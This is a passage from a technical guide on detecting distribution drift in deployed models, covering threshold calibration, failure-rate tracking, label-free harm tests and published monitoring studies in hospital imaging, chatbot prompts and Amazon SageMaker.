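Removing all dependence is rarely possible, so thresholds should come from null streams that contain it:

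1. Set aside several months of traffic from the current system, separate from the reference sample. Check the misbehaviour rate and read some requests from the beginning and end, to make sure that the period doesn't contain the kind of drift the test should detect.
2. Build each null stream week by week. For each week, draw a real week at random and keep its order, so that daily cycles, weekly cycles and bursts survive.
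3. To create more variety, resample users within each week, keeping all of a user's requests and their times together.
4. Run the complete monitor on each stream, with the same filters, representation, windows and schedule as in deployment, and record the largest value of the statistic.
5. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. The chance of a false alarm over a period as long as the streams is then about 5 percent.

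The spread in Leong's false-alarm rates suggests that fifty streams are too few. With 1,000 independent streams, the true rate would probably be between 3.9 and 6.2 percent. But six months of traffic contain only 26 different weeks, and resampling them 1,000 times can't show what happens during a holiday outside that period. The first such holiday will probably cause an alarm.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference that follows harmless changes. Like the week-to-week comparisons discussed earlier, this can hide slow drift, so the operator should also keep a test against the fixed reference sample.

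### Choosing the window length

A short window fills with new inputs quickly, but it has a high threshold. Suppose drift eventually creates a KS gap of Δ, and the test has a window of w inputs and a threshold of τ. After s inputs, new traffic fills a share s/w of the window, and the gap is about Δ · s/w. It reaches the threshold after

s = w · τ/Δ

inputs, provided that Δ is larger than τ. Since τ is roughly proportional to 1/√w, a window 100 times as long can detect a gap one-tenth as large, but takes about ten times as long to detect a large one.

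The table assumes 100,000 reference inputs and a threshold that one window in 365 exceeds without drift. It ignores random variation in the gap.

| Window | Smallest detectable gap | Delay for a gap of 0.5 | Delay for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 36 inputs | Usually missed |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 115 inputs | Often missed |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 381 inputs | 3,800 inputs |

A company can run a short and a long window together, giving each half of the permitted false-alarm rate. The short window detects sudden changes, such as the arrival of a new customer with thousands of users, and the long one detects gradual changes. CUSUM can replace the long window, but its allowance k also determines which drifts it detects quickly.

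The window's length in time matters as well as its number of inputs. At 50,000 requests a day, a window of 10,000 consecutive requests covers less than five hours, so it contains only part of the daily cycle. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the past week covers the whole cycle and takes the same amount of computation to test, but requests affected by a change that began this morning will make up only a small part of the sample.

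## Deciding whether an alarm matters for safety

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but many changes do no harm. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, complained that statistical tests for changes in distribution are "too sensitive and also uninformative" at the usual scale of machine learning data. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) note that earlier researchers had the same problem when they compared new data with a rolling sample of old data. An operator can require a larger change before raising an alarm, test only a score linked to risk, or measure failures directly.

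### Requiring a minimum change

The usual null hypothesis is that two distributions are exactly equal, which is almost never true of real traffic. The operator can instead choose a margin δ in advance and test whether the gap is larger than δ. For the KS statistic, a cautious version raises an alarm when the observed gap exceeds

δ + √(ln(4/α)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/α)/(2m)),

where the two square roots allow for random error in the reference sample and the window. With a margin of 0.05 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.144 with 1,000 inputs in each sample and 0.059 with 100,000. It never falls below 0.05, so more data can't turn a trivial difference into an alarm.

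No margin separates harmless drift from harmful drift. In the IBM sales forecasts described earlier, accuracy did not change despite a gap of 0.065. But a new kind of request that makes up 1 percent of traffic creates a gap of at most 0.01. If the assistant fails on half of those requests, its misbehaviour rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7 percent without triggering an alarm.

### Testing an outlier score

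Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, proposes a test called D-SOS, whose null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantially worse than the old one. It works as follows:

1. Give every input a score that is higher for worse inputs. The score can measure how isolated the input is, how uncertain the model is about it, or how large the model's error is.
2. For each score s in the reference sample, find the share of window inputs that score higher, C_win(s), and the share of reference inputs that do, C_ref(s).
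3. Average C_win(s) · (1 − C_ref(s))² over the reference scores.
4. Compare the result with its values after reshuffling the two samples.

The squared term is near 0 for the lowest scores and near 1 for the highest, so changes among ordinary inputs have little effect on the statistic. Without drift, the statistic is about 1/12. If a share ε of the window scores higher than every reference input, the statistic rises by ε/4. The weighted test can detect such inputs with less than half the data that the unweighted version needs. It is also one-sided, so a window with fewer outliers than usual doesn't raise an alarm.

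Kamulete illustrates the choice of score with the well-known iris flower dataset. In one random split, a classifier two-sample test gave a p-value of about 0.004, but scores based on isolation, prediction error and uncertainty gave no sign that the new sample was worse. In another split, the new sample contained only typical flowers. The isolation score gave no sign that this sample was worse, but the error and uncertainty scores did, because some of the most typical flowers lie where two species overlap and the model confuses them.

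Typical inputs can therefore be risky, and an outlier score misses any drift made up of them, such as the rise in nurses' questions described earlier. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested this kind of drift with windows that contained only ordinary points in changed proportions. A statistic based on the share of outliers missed the change, while MMD and a classifier test detected it. The outlier statistic did better when the windows contained new kinds of points. As the share of new points dropped from 20 to 2 percent, the performance of tests that compare whole samples fell towards chance, while the outlier statistic continued to perform well.

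### Tracking failures directly

A score computed from unlabelled inputs can't show for certain whether a drift is harmful. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's degradation with certainty without labelled data. For an assistant, the label is a grade of whether an output counts as a failure. These grades are easier to get than labels in many other fields, because a reviewer can grade a reply at once, while a hospital must wait two weeks to learn whether a prediction of 14-day survival was right.

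When only a few inputs can be graded, one approach is to grade those most typical of the new traffic. Rabanser and colleagues suggested training a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, labelling the inputs it most confidently classifies as new, and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. This heuristic has no guarantee and doesn't estimate the overall failure rate, but it focuses limited grading on the inputs that reflect the change.

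Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a method with a guarantee. It needs a graded reference sample, a stream of graded outputs from deployment, and a tolerance for how much the failure rate may rise:

1. Compute an upper confidence limit U on the old failure rate.
2. As new grades arrive, singly or in delayed batches, update a lower confidence limit L on the average failure rate since monitoring began. This limit has to be valid at all times at once, like the betting tests described earlier.
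3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If each limit has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. This guarantee holds for any type of drift, including concept shift, as long as the graded cases are independent.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits in three ways and tolerated a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although this arguably matters least to a human reader. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently caused a harmful drop in performance. An alarm from a drift test would have been justified for every one of these changes.

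An assistant with a failure rate of 0.2 percent needs a much smaller tolerance. Estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million graded outputs with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how variable the data are. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to low variance, which require far fewer outputs. By a normal approximation, a single check requires about 8,000, and continuous tracking requires more.

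The average failure rate since monitoring began also reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the rate was 2 percent for the first 10,000 graded outputs and then jumps to 5 percent, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. Even without sampling error, the average doesn't pass 3 percent until after another 5,000 outputs. Starting a new test at every step solves this, but it guarantees only a long average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay shrinks as the rise in the failure rate grows.

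A language model can reduce the amount of human grading. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many from a model, using the estimate

(model's failure rate on the large sample) + (true failure rate − model's failure rate on the small sample).

Suppose a model grader flags 3.0 percent of 10,000 replies as failures. On another 500 replies, the grader flags 2.6 percent and human reviewers find failures in 2.0 percent. The grader overcounts by 0.6 percentage points on this second set, so the estimated failure rate is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4 percent. This correction removes the grader's bias, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the grader is.

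The saving was modest in their experiment with a small language model that answered exam questions. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the tolerance at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for true labels alone. With a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. These tests allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delays.

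### Estimating harm without grades

Without labels, a monitor can still look for signs that the model is less reliable on the new inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors and tracks the share of inputs with a high estimated error. It uses labelled data to choose the cut-off for a high estimate, so that few inputs above it are false positives. However, confirming that the estimates are still accurate after a drift requires new labels.

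Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, describe Detectron, the disagreement test mentioned in the discussion of overfitting. It needs the classifier, its labelled training data and as few as ten unlabelled new inputs:

1. Train a copy of the classifier to stay correct on the training data but to disagree with the original on the n new inputs. Each new input has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so all the disagreements together count for less than one correct training answer.
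2. Set aside the inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Stop after five copies.
3. Compute the share of new inputs on which any copy disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with ordinary inputs in place of new ones, and raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile.

A copy can disagree with the original classifier without losing accuracy only where the training data don't determine the answer, and there the original's answer is less trustworthy. A variant compares the uncertainty of the copies' combined predictions. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both methods on photographs collected slightly differently from the training set, tissue slides from another hospital, and heart patients from other health systems. The table gives the share of trials that raised an alarm with 10 and with 50 new inputs, at a 5 percent false-alarm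 rate.

| Test | Photographs | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, uncertainty | 35% → 92% | 97% → 100% | 45% → 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% → 83% | 97% → 96% | 24% → 82% |
| KS on classifier outputs | 7% → 12% | 16% → 87% | 13% → 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% → 4% | 11% → 59% | 15% → 98% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 24% → 5% | 42% → 69% | 9% → 27% |

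This is high power for so few inputs. But all three shifts lowered the classifier's accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether Detectron ignores harmless drift. Its calibration limits false alarms only when the inputs haven't changed. The accompanying theorem shows that extra disagreement on unseen inputs implies drift, but not that the drift is harmful. The theorem also applies to a version of Detectron that splits the new sample, rather than the version in the table.

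In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested their method, D3M, on both harmless and harmful drift. D3M uses random variations of the classifier's last layer instead of retrained copies, so it needs no training data after deployment. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its accuracy barely fell on later records, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that included other age groups, accuracy fell clearly, and both D3M and the other methods detected it.

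D3M's results varied widely between runs. With 50 heart patients, it detected the drift in 69 percent of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points. The comparison with Detectron also favours D3M, because D3M had a 10 percent false-alarm rate, while the Detectron figures that Nguyen and colleagues list match those published for a 5 percent rate.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, so the data must show that the model is still accurate enough. The test fits a logistic regression on labelled data to predict whether each answer is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. It then compares the average predicted accuracy on the old test set and the new data, and returns "suitable" if a t-test rejects the null hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise.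 Too little data therefore leads to an inconclusive result rather than false reassurance.

The cap on wrong approvals holds only if the predicted accuracies are right on average for the new data, which nobody can check without labels. Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the new data and using it to correct the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the regression is accurate on the old test set. If it predicts 94 percent accuracy on the new sample but the true figure is 90 percent, the margin shrinks to 1 point.

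In nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use from satellite images, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, though it made some errors when the fall was smaller. That is too coarse for an assistant whose misbehaviour rate could rise from 0.2 to 3 percent, a change of less than 3 points. Pouget and colleagues also warn that the method addresses average performance and assumes honest users. Like Detectron and D3M, it works on classifiers with a fixed set of answers, so a company could apply it to a safety classifier but not directly to an assistant's free text.

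### Re-evaluating after an alarm

For an assistant, grading fresh outputs is usually the best way to find out whether the old evaluation still applies. Suppose the company's 0.2 percent failure rate came from 20 failures in 10,000 graded spring conversations. In the autumn, a drift test raises an alarm on a window of 20,000 requests. Before grading anything, the company decides to accept a failure rate of up to 0.4 percent overall and 1 percent for any one kind of request.

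It grades the replies to 3,000 requests drawn at random from the window. It also uses a classifier to rank all 20,000 requests by how typical they are of the new traffic, scoring each request with a version of the classifier that was not trained on that request. It then grades the replies to 300 requests drawn at random from the top 5 percent. Most of these are nurses' questions about doses. The confidence intervals are exact binomial intervals.

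| Sample | Graded | Failures | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring reference | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20% | 0.12–0.31% |
| Random sample of the window | 3,000 | 9 | 0.30% | 0.14–0.57% |
| Most novel 5 percent of the window | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 2.1–6.9% |
| Random sample without the most novel 5 percent | 2,850 | 3 | 0.11% | 0.02–0.31% |

The random sample alone is inconclusive. Its interval overlaps the spring one but also extends above 0.4 percent, so the company can't claim that the old rate still holds. If the true rate is 0.3 percent, the company would need about 15,500 graded replies for the interval to exclude 0.4 percent.

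The alarm matters for safety because even the lower end of the interval for the novel requests' failure rate is twice the 1 percent limit. These requests make up 5 percent of traffic and fail 4 percent of the time, so they add 0.2 points to the overall failure rate, or about two-thirds of all failures. For the rest of the traffic, the upper end of the interval is 0.31 percent, which is within the limit. The old evaluation therefore still holds for ordinary requests but not for the nurses' questions.

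The company should also check how the spring evaluation covered similar requests. Suppose only 40 of the 10,000 reference requests score as high on the classifier's ranking, and none of those 40 failed. This looks reassuring, but if the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This "rule of three" gives the 95 percent upper limit after zero failures. For 40 requests, it is about 7.5 percent. The spring evaluation was therefore compatible with a 4 percent failure rate on these questions all along. The assistant may be no worse at them than before, and the rate may have risen only because they became more common.

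The rule also shows how much grading a claim of safety needs:

| Inputs graded without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A sample of 1,500 is the smallest that can show a failure rate is below 0.2 percent, and it can do so only if it contains no failures. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 0.32 percent. Even if the true rate is 0.05 percent, more than half of such samples will contain at least one failure. The 3/n limit also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80 percent, the limit rises to 3.75/n.

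### Harm without an alarm

The opposite error is to keep trusting an evaluation because no alarm has sounded. A test can miss rare new inputs, since a small share of new requests changes every distance only slightly. In the simulation of low contamination described earlier, Leong also tested a moving average that gives recent scores more weight. Like CUSUM, it raised an alarm only when the new kind of input reached 4 percent of traffic, and at that level it took about 920 inputs to do so.

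No choice of test or threshold will detect drift that affects only information the representation discards. A drift test can also miss inputs that someone has deliberately made to look ordinary, so it can't replace safeguards against misuse.

A partial remedy is to grade a small random sample of replies every day, even when there is no alarm. At 100 replies a day, a company grades 3,000 in 30 days and expects six failures if the failure rate is 0.2 percent. If it investigates whenever there are 11 or more, it has about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm each month and a 97 percent chance of noticing a tripled rate. This works for any failure the grader can recognise, whatever the cause, including a change in the model itself. But it will probably miss a severe failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies, which still requires targeted tests.

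### Matching the response to the finding

Nguyen and colleagues list several possible responses to an alarm: retraining, a deeper audit, adapting the model, or a shadow deployment, in which a new model runs alongside the old one without users seeing its output. They suggest that hospitals log alarms for regular review by a committee. A company can start with the cheapest check and take stronger measures as the evidence requires:

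| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A logging fault or a burst of duplicates explains the alarm | Fix the data and rerun the test |
| Failure rates are clearly within the limits | Keep the evaluation and renew the reference |
| An interval extends on both sides of its limit | Grade more replies and rerun the safety evaluations on fresh traffic |
| One kind of request clearly exceeds its limit | Restrict that use until a fix passes a new evaluation |
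| The overall rate clearly exceeds its limit | Withdraw the old rate and restrict the system more widely |

In the example, the company could stop the assistant from answering questions about doses, or send those answers to a pharmacist first, while everyone else uses it as before. If the possible harm is severe, the company should impose this restriction as soon as it recognises the new kind of request, and lift it if the grades turn out well. Reweighting the spring grades to match the autumn traffic cannot replace new grading here, because the weights can become unreliable without warning and 40 old requests with no failures contain too little information.

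The company should update the reference sample last, because adding the nurses' questions to it would stop the alarm whether or not the assistant had become safe for nurses. It should add the questions only with their grades, and only after it has fixed the failures or decided to accept the new failure rate. It should then publish that rate in place of the old one.

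## What published monitoring studies found

Much of the evidence on drift in real records comes from chest X-rays taken around March 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients at hospitals within weeks, and researchers could later use radiologists' reports to check whether their classifiers had become less accurate.

### The same pandemic at two hospital systems

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 findings. Their reference moved with time, as each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. They represented each image by 512 numbers from an autoencoder and the classifier's 14 outputs, and tested for drift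 using MMD with a permutation threshold.

The test detected both the start and the end of the first COVID-19 wave, each with a delay. It probably detected the end because pandemic X-rays had by then become its moving reference. Although the inputs had drifted, the classifier's average AUC for telling images with a disease from images without it hardly changed.

Averaging scores over 14 findings can hide changes in individual ones. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. An automatic labeller extracted the reference answers from the radiologists' reports, and the researchers warn that drift can affect such labels too.

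Detection depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected a change when men's X-rays replaced 40 percent of the new sample. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small hospital might wait months for 4,000 new X-rays.

The test was also more sensitive to increases in some age groups than in others. It detected a shift when 5 percent of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but detected one toward patients over 65 only when 30 percent was replaced. Part of this difference arises because most patients were already over 65, so many of the replacements swapped one older patient for another. Even so, the older group's share had to rise by more than twice as much before the test detected the change, from 62 to about 73 percent, compared with 6 to about 11 percent for the younger group.

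Drift can also make an accuracy check misleading. In an example from the paper, a hospital whose patients are 90 percent men tests a triage tool each month on 90 men and 10 women. The tool is wrong about 7 of the men and 2 of the women, or 9 percent overall. If the patients become 90 percent women and the hospital keeps testing on 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure a 9 percent error rate, but the true rate will be about 19 percent.

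Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, studied the same event at Massachusetts General Hospital, using 90,581 X-ray examinations from July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months of data, used the next three months as a fixed reference, and reported the classifier's accuracy for each finding. Their monitor, MMC+, gives equal weight to three representations: metadata about the patient and the scan, a 1,024-number embedding from a pretrained medical image model, and the classifier's outputs. It uses the Wasserstein distance for numerical variables and the Hellinger distance for categorical ones. Unlike the population stability index, the Hellinger distance stays finite when a new category appears.

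For each 30-day window W, the monitor draws two subsets U and V from the reference, both the same size as the window, and computes

D(U, W) − D(U, V).

The second term removes the distance that two samples would show even without drift. The monitor averages the result over 20 draws and standardises it by how much windows within the reference period differ from the rest of that period. The threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality, under which a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 has a probability of at most 1/(1 + T²) of exceeding T, whatever its distribution. For a probability of 1 percent, T is √99, which the team rounded to 10. This is very cautious, since a threshold of 2.3 would be enough for a normally distributed score.

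MMC+ rose sharply in mid-March 2020, after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on March 10, and stayed high until the data ended. The study's counts of missed windows imply that the alarm came 27 days after the declaration, when more than nine-tenths of the data in the window was new.

The monitor raised no alarms in the 234 windows before the emergency, but this is weaker evidence than 234 independent windows would provide. The windows start one day apart, so neighbouring ones are nearly identical, and judging by their dates, most overlap the months that supplied the training or reference data. Only 69 days lie between the reference period and the emergency, enough for two non-overlapping 30-day windows.

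The table gives the share of windows in which the classifier's AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its average in the reference period.

| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ at 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 85% | 81% |
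| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 100% |

As the data drifted outside the normal range, the classifier became worse at detecting enlarged hearts but better at detecting lung opacity. A change in X-ray views may explain the decline. In the metadata, the share of X-rays taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, rose from under 20 percent to over 40 percent by mid-2020.

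Performance also changed without an alarm. The AUC for cardiomegaly was outside its normal range in 29 percent of the windows below the threshold, although the paper describes performance in those windows as consistently normal. Some of these windows probably fall in the 27 days before the alarm.

When Merkow and colleagues replaced the reference with data from the last three months of 2020, MMC+ returned to its normal range. They describe this as restoring the model's stability, but a new reference changes only the monitor. Detection of enlarged hearts stayed poor throughout the period.

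The researchers also tried p-values from MMD and from Bonferroni-corrected KS and chi-squared tests. These repeatedly signalled drift when nothing substantial had changed, but the paper gives no count of the false alarms. Several of them work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring products and has applied for a patent on this kind of method.

### Why alarms and accuracy come apart

An earlier version of the same monitor seemed to follow accuracy more closely. In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) compared a Spanish hospital's X-rays from 2014 with a reference set from 2013. They used KS and chi-squared statistics on metadata, autoencoder codes and classifier outputs, but ignored the p-values because they were noisy. Accuracy did not visibly fall on the real stream, so the team created drift artificially.

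Adding side views to a stream of front views lowered the AUC from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and using only side views lowered it to about 0.75. The similarity score fell at both steps. Adding three X-rays of children for every original X-ray lowered the similarity score much more steeply than the accuracy on pneumonia. The researchers still considered the alarm appropriate, because regulators don't usually clear such models for children.

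In another experiment, they filled the stream with X-rays that the classifier tended to get wrong, and the similarity score clearly followed the fall in AUC. But the score weighted each statistic based on its correlation with accuracy, and the team had calculated those weights after adding X-rays selected in much the same way. Without the weights, the score barely distinguished the harder streams from the easier one. The close match may therefore not extend to other kinds of drift.

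Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show directly how a test can detect drift that has no effect on a classifier. The last layer of a classifier computes its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is the representation of an image. If v is a direction for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) + b = Wh + b,

so moving every image along v changes the representation but not the outputs. Their two chest X-ray classifiers each had 1,024 coordinates, 18 outputs and 1,013 independent directions of this kind. In six trials, the team shifted the images along such a direction. MMD on the first 64 principal components raised an alarm every time, and MMD on five of the outputs never did.

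They then altered the images in 30 more ordinary ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them. The representation test raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the output test in 52 percent. On unaltered images, each test raised false alarms in one or two of 30 windows per classifier. In a typical case, about 87 percent of the squared change in the representation lay in directions that did not affect the five outputs.

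The opposite error also occurred. With two other networks, the team shifted the outputs directly, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, while the representation test detected none.

Shifts in the output probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities would become, while MMD on the representation best predicted losses in AUC. The alterations were artificial, and the two main classifiers fell short of the study's own quality standard, although the two additional ones met theirs. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to the output probabilities may be a safety classifier's scores on its replies, which a monitor could test alongside the embeddings of the requests.

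### Monitoring in everyday hospital use

The experiments above replayed old records, but *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes live monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 imaging algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. The team bases its limits for the number of runs on earlier years, and its limits for patient characteristics and scanner settings on the development data. It uses control charts, KS and chi-squared tests, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The system also sends alerts when a new scanner model appears or a numeric value falls outside its previous range.

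Simple counts revealed several of the problems reported in the paper. One algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero because someone had renamed a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. Another algorithm stopped running after a change to the computer system, and the clinic retired it.

The clearest case of harmful input drift involved an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. It often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. Staff reported the failures one at a time, but each looked different. The team found the pattern only in the annual review, when a chi-squared test showed that failures were far more common on the new scanners. Further analysis traced the failures to unusually large images and thin slices.

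The harm was easy to verify because the algorithm returned nothing. Specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5 percent and concealed the trend. The team changed the routing rules to exclude these images while it developed a new model. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate or the cost of the monitoring. Staff might report a fluent but wrong answer about a dose far less often than a missing image.

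Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts, again with old X-rays. To monitor inputs, the platform computes Hotelling's T² for each image, which measures how far the image's embedding is from the average. The threshold is slightly above the 90th percentile of these distances in the same data, so a little under 10 percent of images should exceed it with or without drift. The small share of outliers the study found is therefore weak evidence about whether the inputs had changed. Most of the outliers had image-quality problems that staff could correct.

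The study has input results from only one trust, because the platform deleted the other's raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team extracted them. The team didn't compare the tools' findings with correct diagnoses, and some authors work for the company that makes the platform. An operator who wants to investigate an alarm later should keep inputs and outputs for longer than a month.

### Thirteen months of chatbot prompts

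The largest of these studies on language-model prompts is Seegmiller and Preum's study of WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. They made 192 comparisons between training prompts and prompts a model might receive later: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places. Each comparison used 1,000 prompts from each set.

One study's main measure, MAUVE, compares how often clusters of similar embeddings occur in two datasets. A score near 1 means almost complete overlap, but MAUVE has no built-in p-value or alarm threshold. The evidence for real drift is that comparisons across time averaged 0.54, while 72 pairs of random samples averaged 0.96.

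The average of 0.05 across places is harder to interpret. The study kept only prompts that WildChat marked as English, but its example from Paris is in French, so language may account for some of the difference. Heavy users may also contribute. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and found that high-volume users often sent variations of one template, so a few such users could dominate the sample from a single city.

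The paper summarises the effect on performance as a 73 percent average loss. This is the mean of the loss rates described earlier, 44 percent across time and 87 percent across user groups, and a rate of 88 percent across places. In each comparison, GPT-4o judged two models' answers to 100 prompts, and a loss means that it preferred the answer from the oracle, the model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the new ones. The loss rate doesn't measure a fall in accuracy or how often a model misbehaves, because it would be 73 percent if both models answered every prompt correctly but the oracle's answers were slightly better on 73 of them.

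The loss rates across time and across user groups are also not directly comparable. In the comparisons across time, the oracle trained on everything up to the test month, including the older model's training period. In the other comparisons, the two models trained on prompts from different groups or places. The models compared across time were therefore more alike, which probably explains part of the gap between 44 and 87 percent. This weakens the earlier evidence that the size of a drift is a poor guide to its harm. Across time, both the drift and the loss rate tended to grow with the number of months between training and testing.

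The experiments took about 1,200 hours on an A100 graphics processor, including training and generating answers. They used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own users' prompts. The effect of other users on a large general-purpose assistant could be much smaller.

### Why Amazon chose simple distances

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that Amazon launched in December 2019 to monitor its customers' models. The customer supplies a baseline dataset, and the service compares recent traffic with it, usually one column at a time and as often as every hour.

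The service uses variants of the t-test, which compares means, and of the KS test. Both test whether the two distributions differ by more than a margin ε, which is similar to the margin δ in the previous section. The paper gives several reasons for this choice. A customer without statistical training can understand a difference in means and choose a limit for it, while MMD requires choosing a kernel and its settings. With large amounts of traffic, a test for exact equality would detect trivial changes. The service also keeps a significance test because some customers have little traffic.

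These statistics also take little computation across many servers. Each server needs to store only the count and sum of its values, and dividing the combined sum by the combined count gives the overall mean. The service uses a similar summary, called a sketch, for approximate histograms. For an error of ε, a sketch needs memory proportional to 1/ε, while a random sample needs memory proportional to 1/ε². At an error of 1 percent, a sketch needs roughly 100 units of storage and a random sample roughly 10,000.

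Amazon's KS variant takes the largest difference between matching bars of two histograms, whereas the KS statistic defined earlier takes the largest difference between cumulative distributions. If 20 percent of new requests spread evenly over ten previously empty bars at the top of the range, the KS gap is 0.20, but the largest difference between bars can be as small as 0.02. A customer who uses many narrow bars therefore needs a much smaller margin.

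For text, the paper describes a custom monitor that computes the cosine similarity between each new request's BERT embedding and every training embedding, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the average similarity for a new request e is

(1/N) Σ e · eᵢ = e · m,

where m is the mean of the N training embeddings. The monitor therefore reduces each request to its position along one fixed direction. If nurses' questions about doses lie as far along m as the recipe requests they replace, the average doesn't change and no alarm follows.

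Two of the paper's examples show different kinds of failure. In one, a lender made applicants' age optional, and the monitor flagged the change in the data. The other is an example of concept shift. Interest rates fell, so applicants could afford larger loans on the same income, and a model trained when rates were higher rejected too many of them. The alert came from comparing predictions with actual outcomes, and a monitor that looked only at the applications could have missed the problem.

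Capturing the data changed processor and memory use by less than 1 percent, but that figure excludes the analysis, which runs separately. Almost half of customers add their own code to transform the data before or after the analysis, often because the logged requests are compressed or lack the processing that the model applies. The paper does not report how often customers' drift alarms were false or how many preceded a loss of accuracy.

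### The evidence across the cases

The table shows how each study checked performance and false alarms.

| Study | Source of the drift | Check on performance | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kore and colleagues | Pandemic and artificial changes | Labels from radiology reports | No rate given |
| Merkow and colleagues | Pandemic | Labels from radiology reports | None in 234 overlapping windows |
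| Soin and colleagues | Artificial changes | Labels from reports and radiologists | No rate given |
| Badea and colleagues | Artificial changes | Labels in a public dataset | 1 or 2 in 30 windows |
| Cook and colleagues | Everyday hospital use | Failed runs and staff corrections | No rate given |
| Luis and colleagues | Replayed hospital records | No diagnostic labels | No measured rate |
| Seegmiller and Preum | Real prompts in constructed comparisons | Preferences of GPT-4o | Random pairs as a baseline, but no alarms |
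| Nigenda and colleagues | Customers' traffic | Outcomes, where customers supply them | No rate given for drift alarms |

Only the first two studies checked a drift alarm on real traffic against labels, and both used chest X-rays taken during the same pandemic. One reported that average accuracy held, and the other reported that some findings on the X-rays became harder to detect while others became easier. Both can be true, because gains on some findings can offset losses on others in the average. For an assistant, the equivalent precaution is to measure misbehaviour separately for each kind of request.

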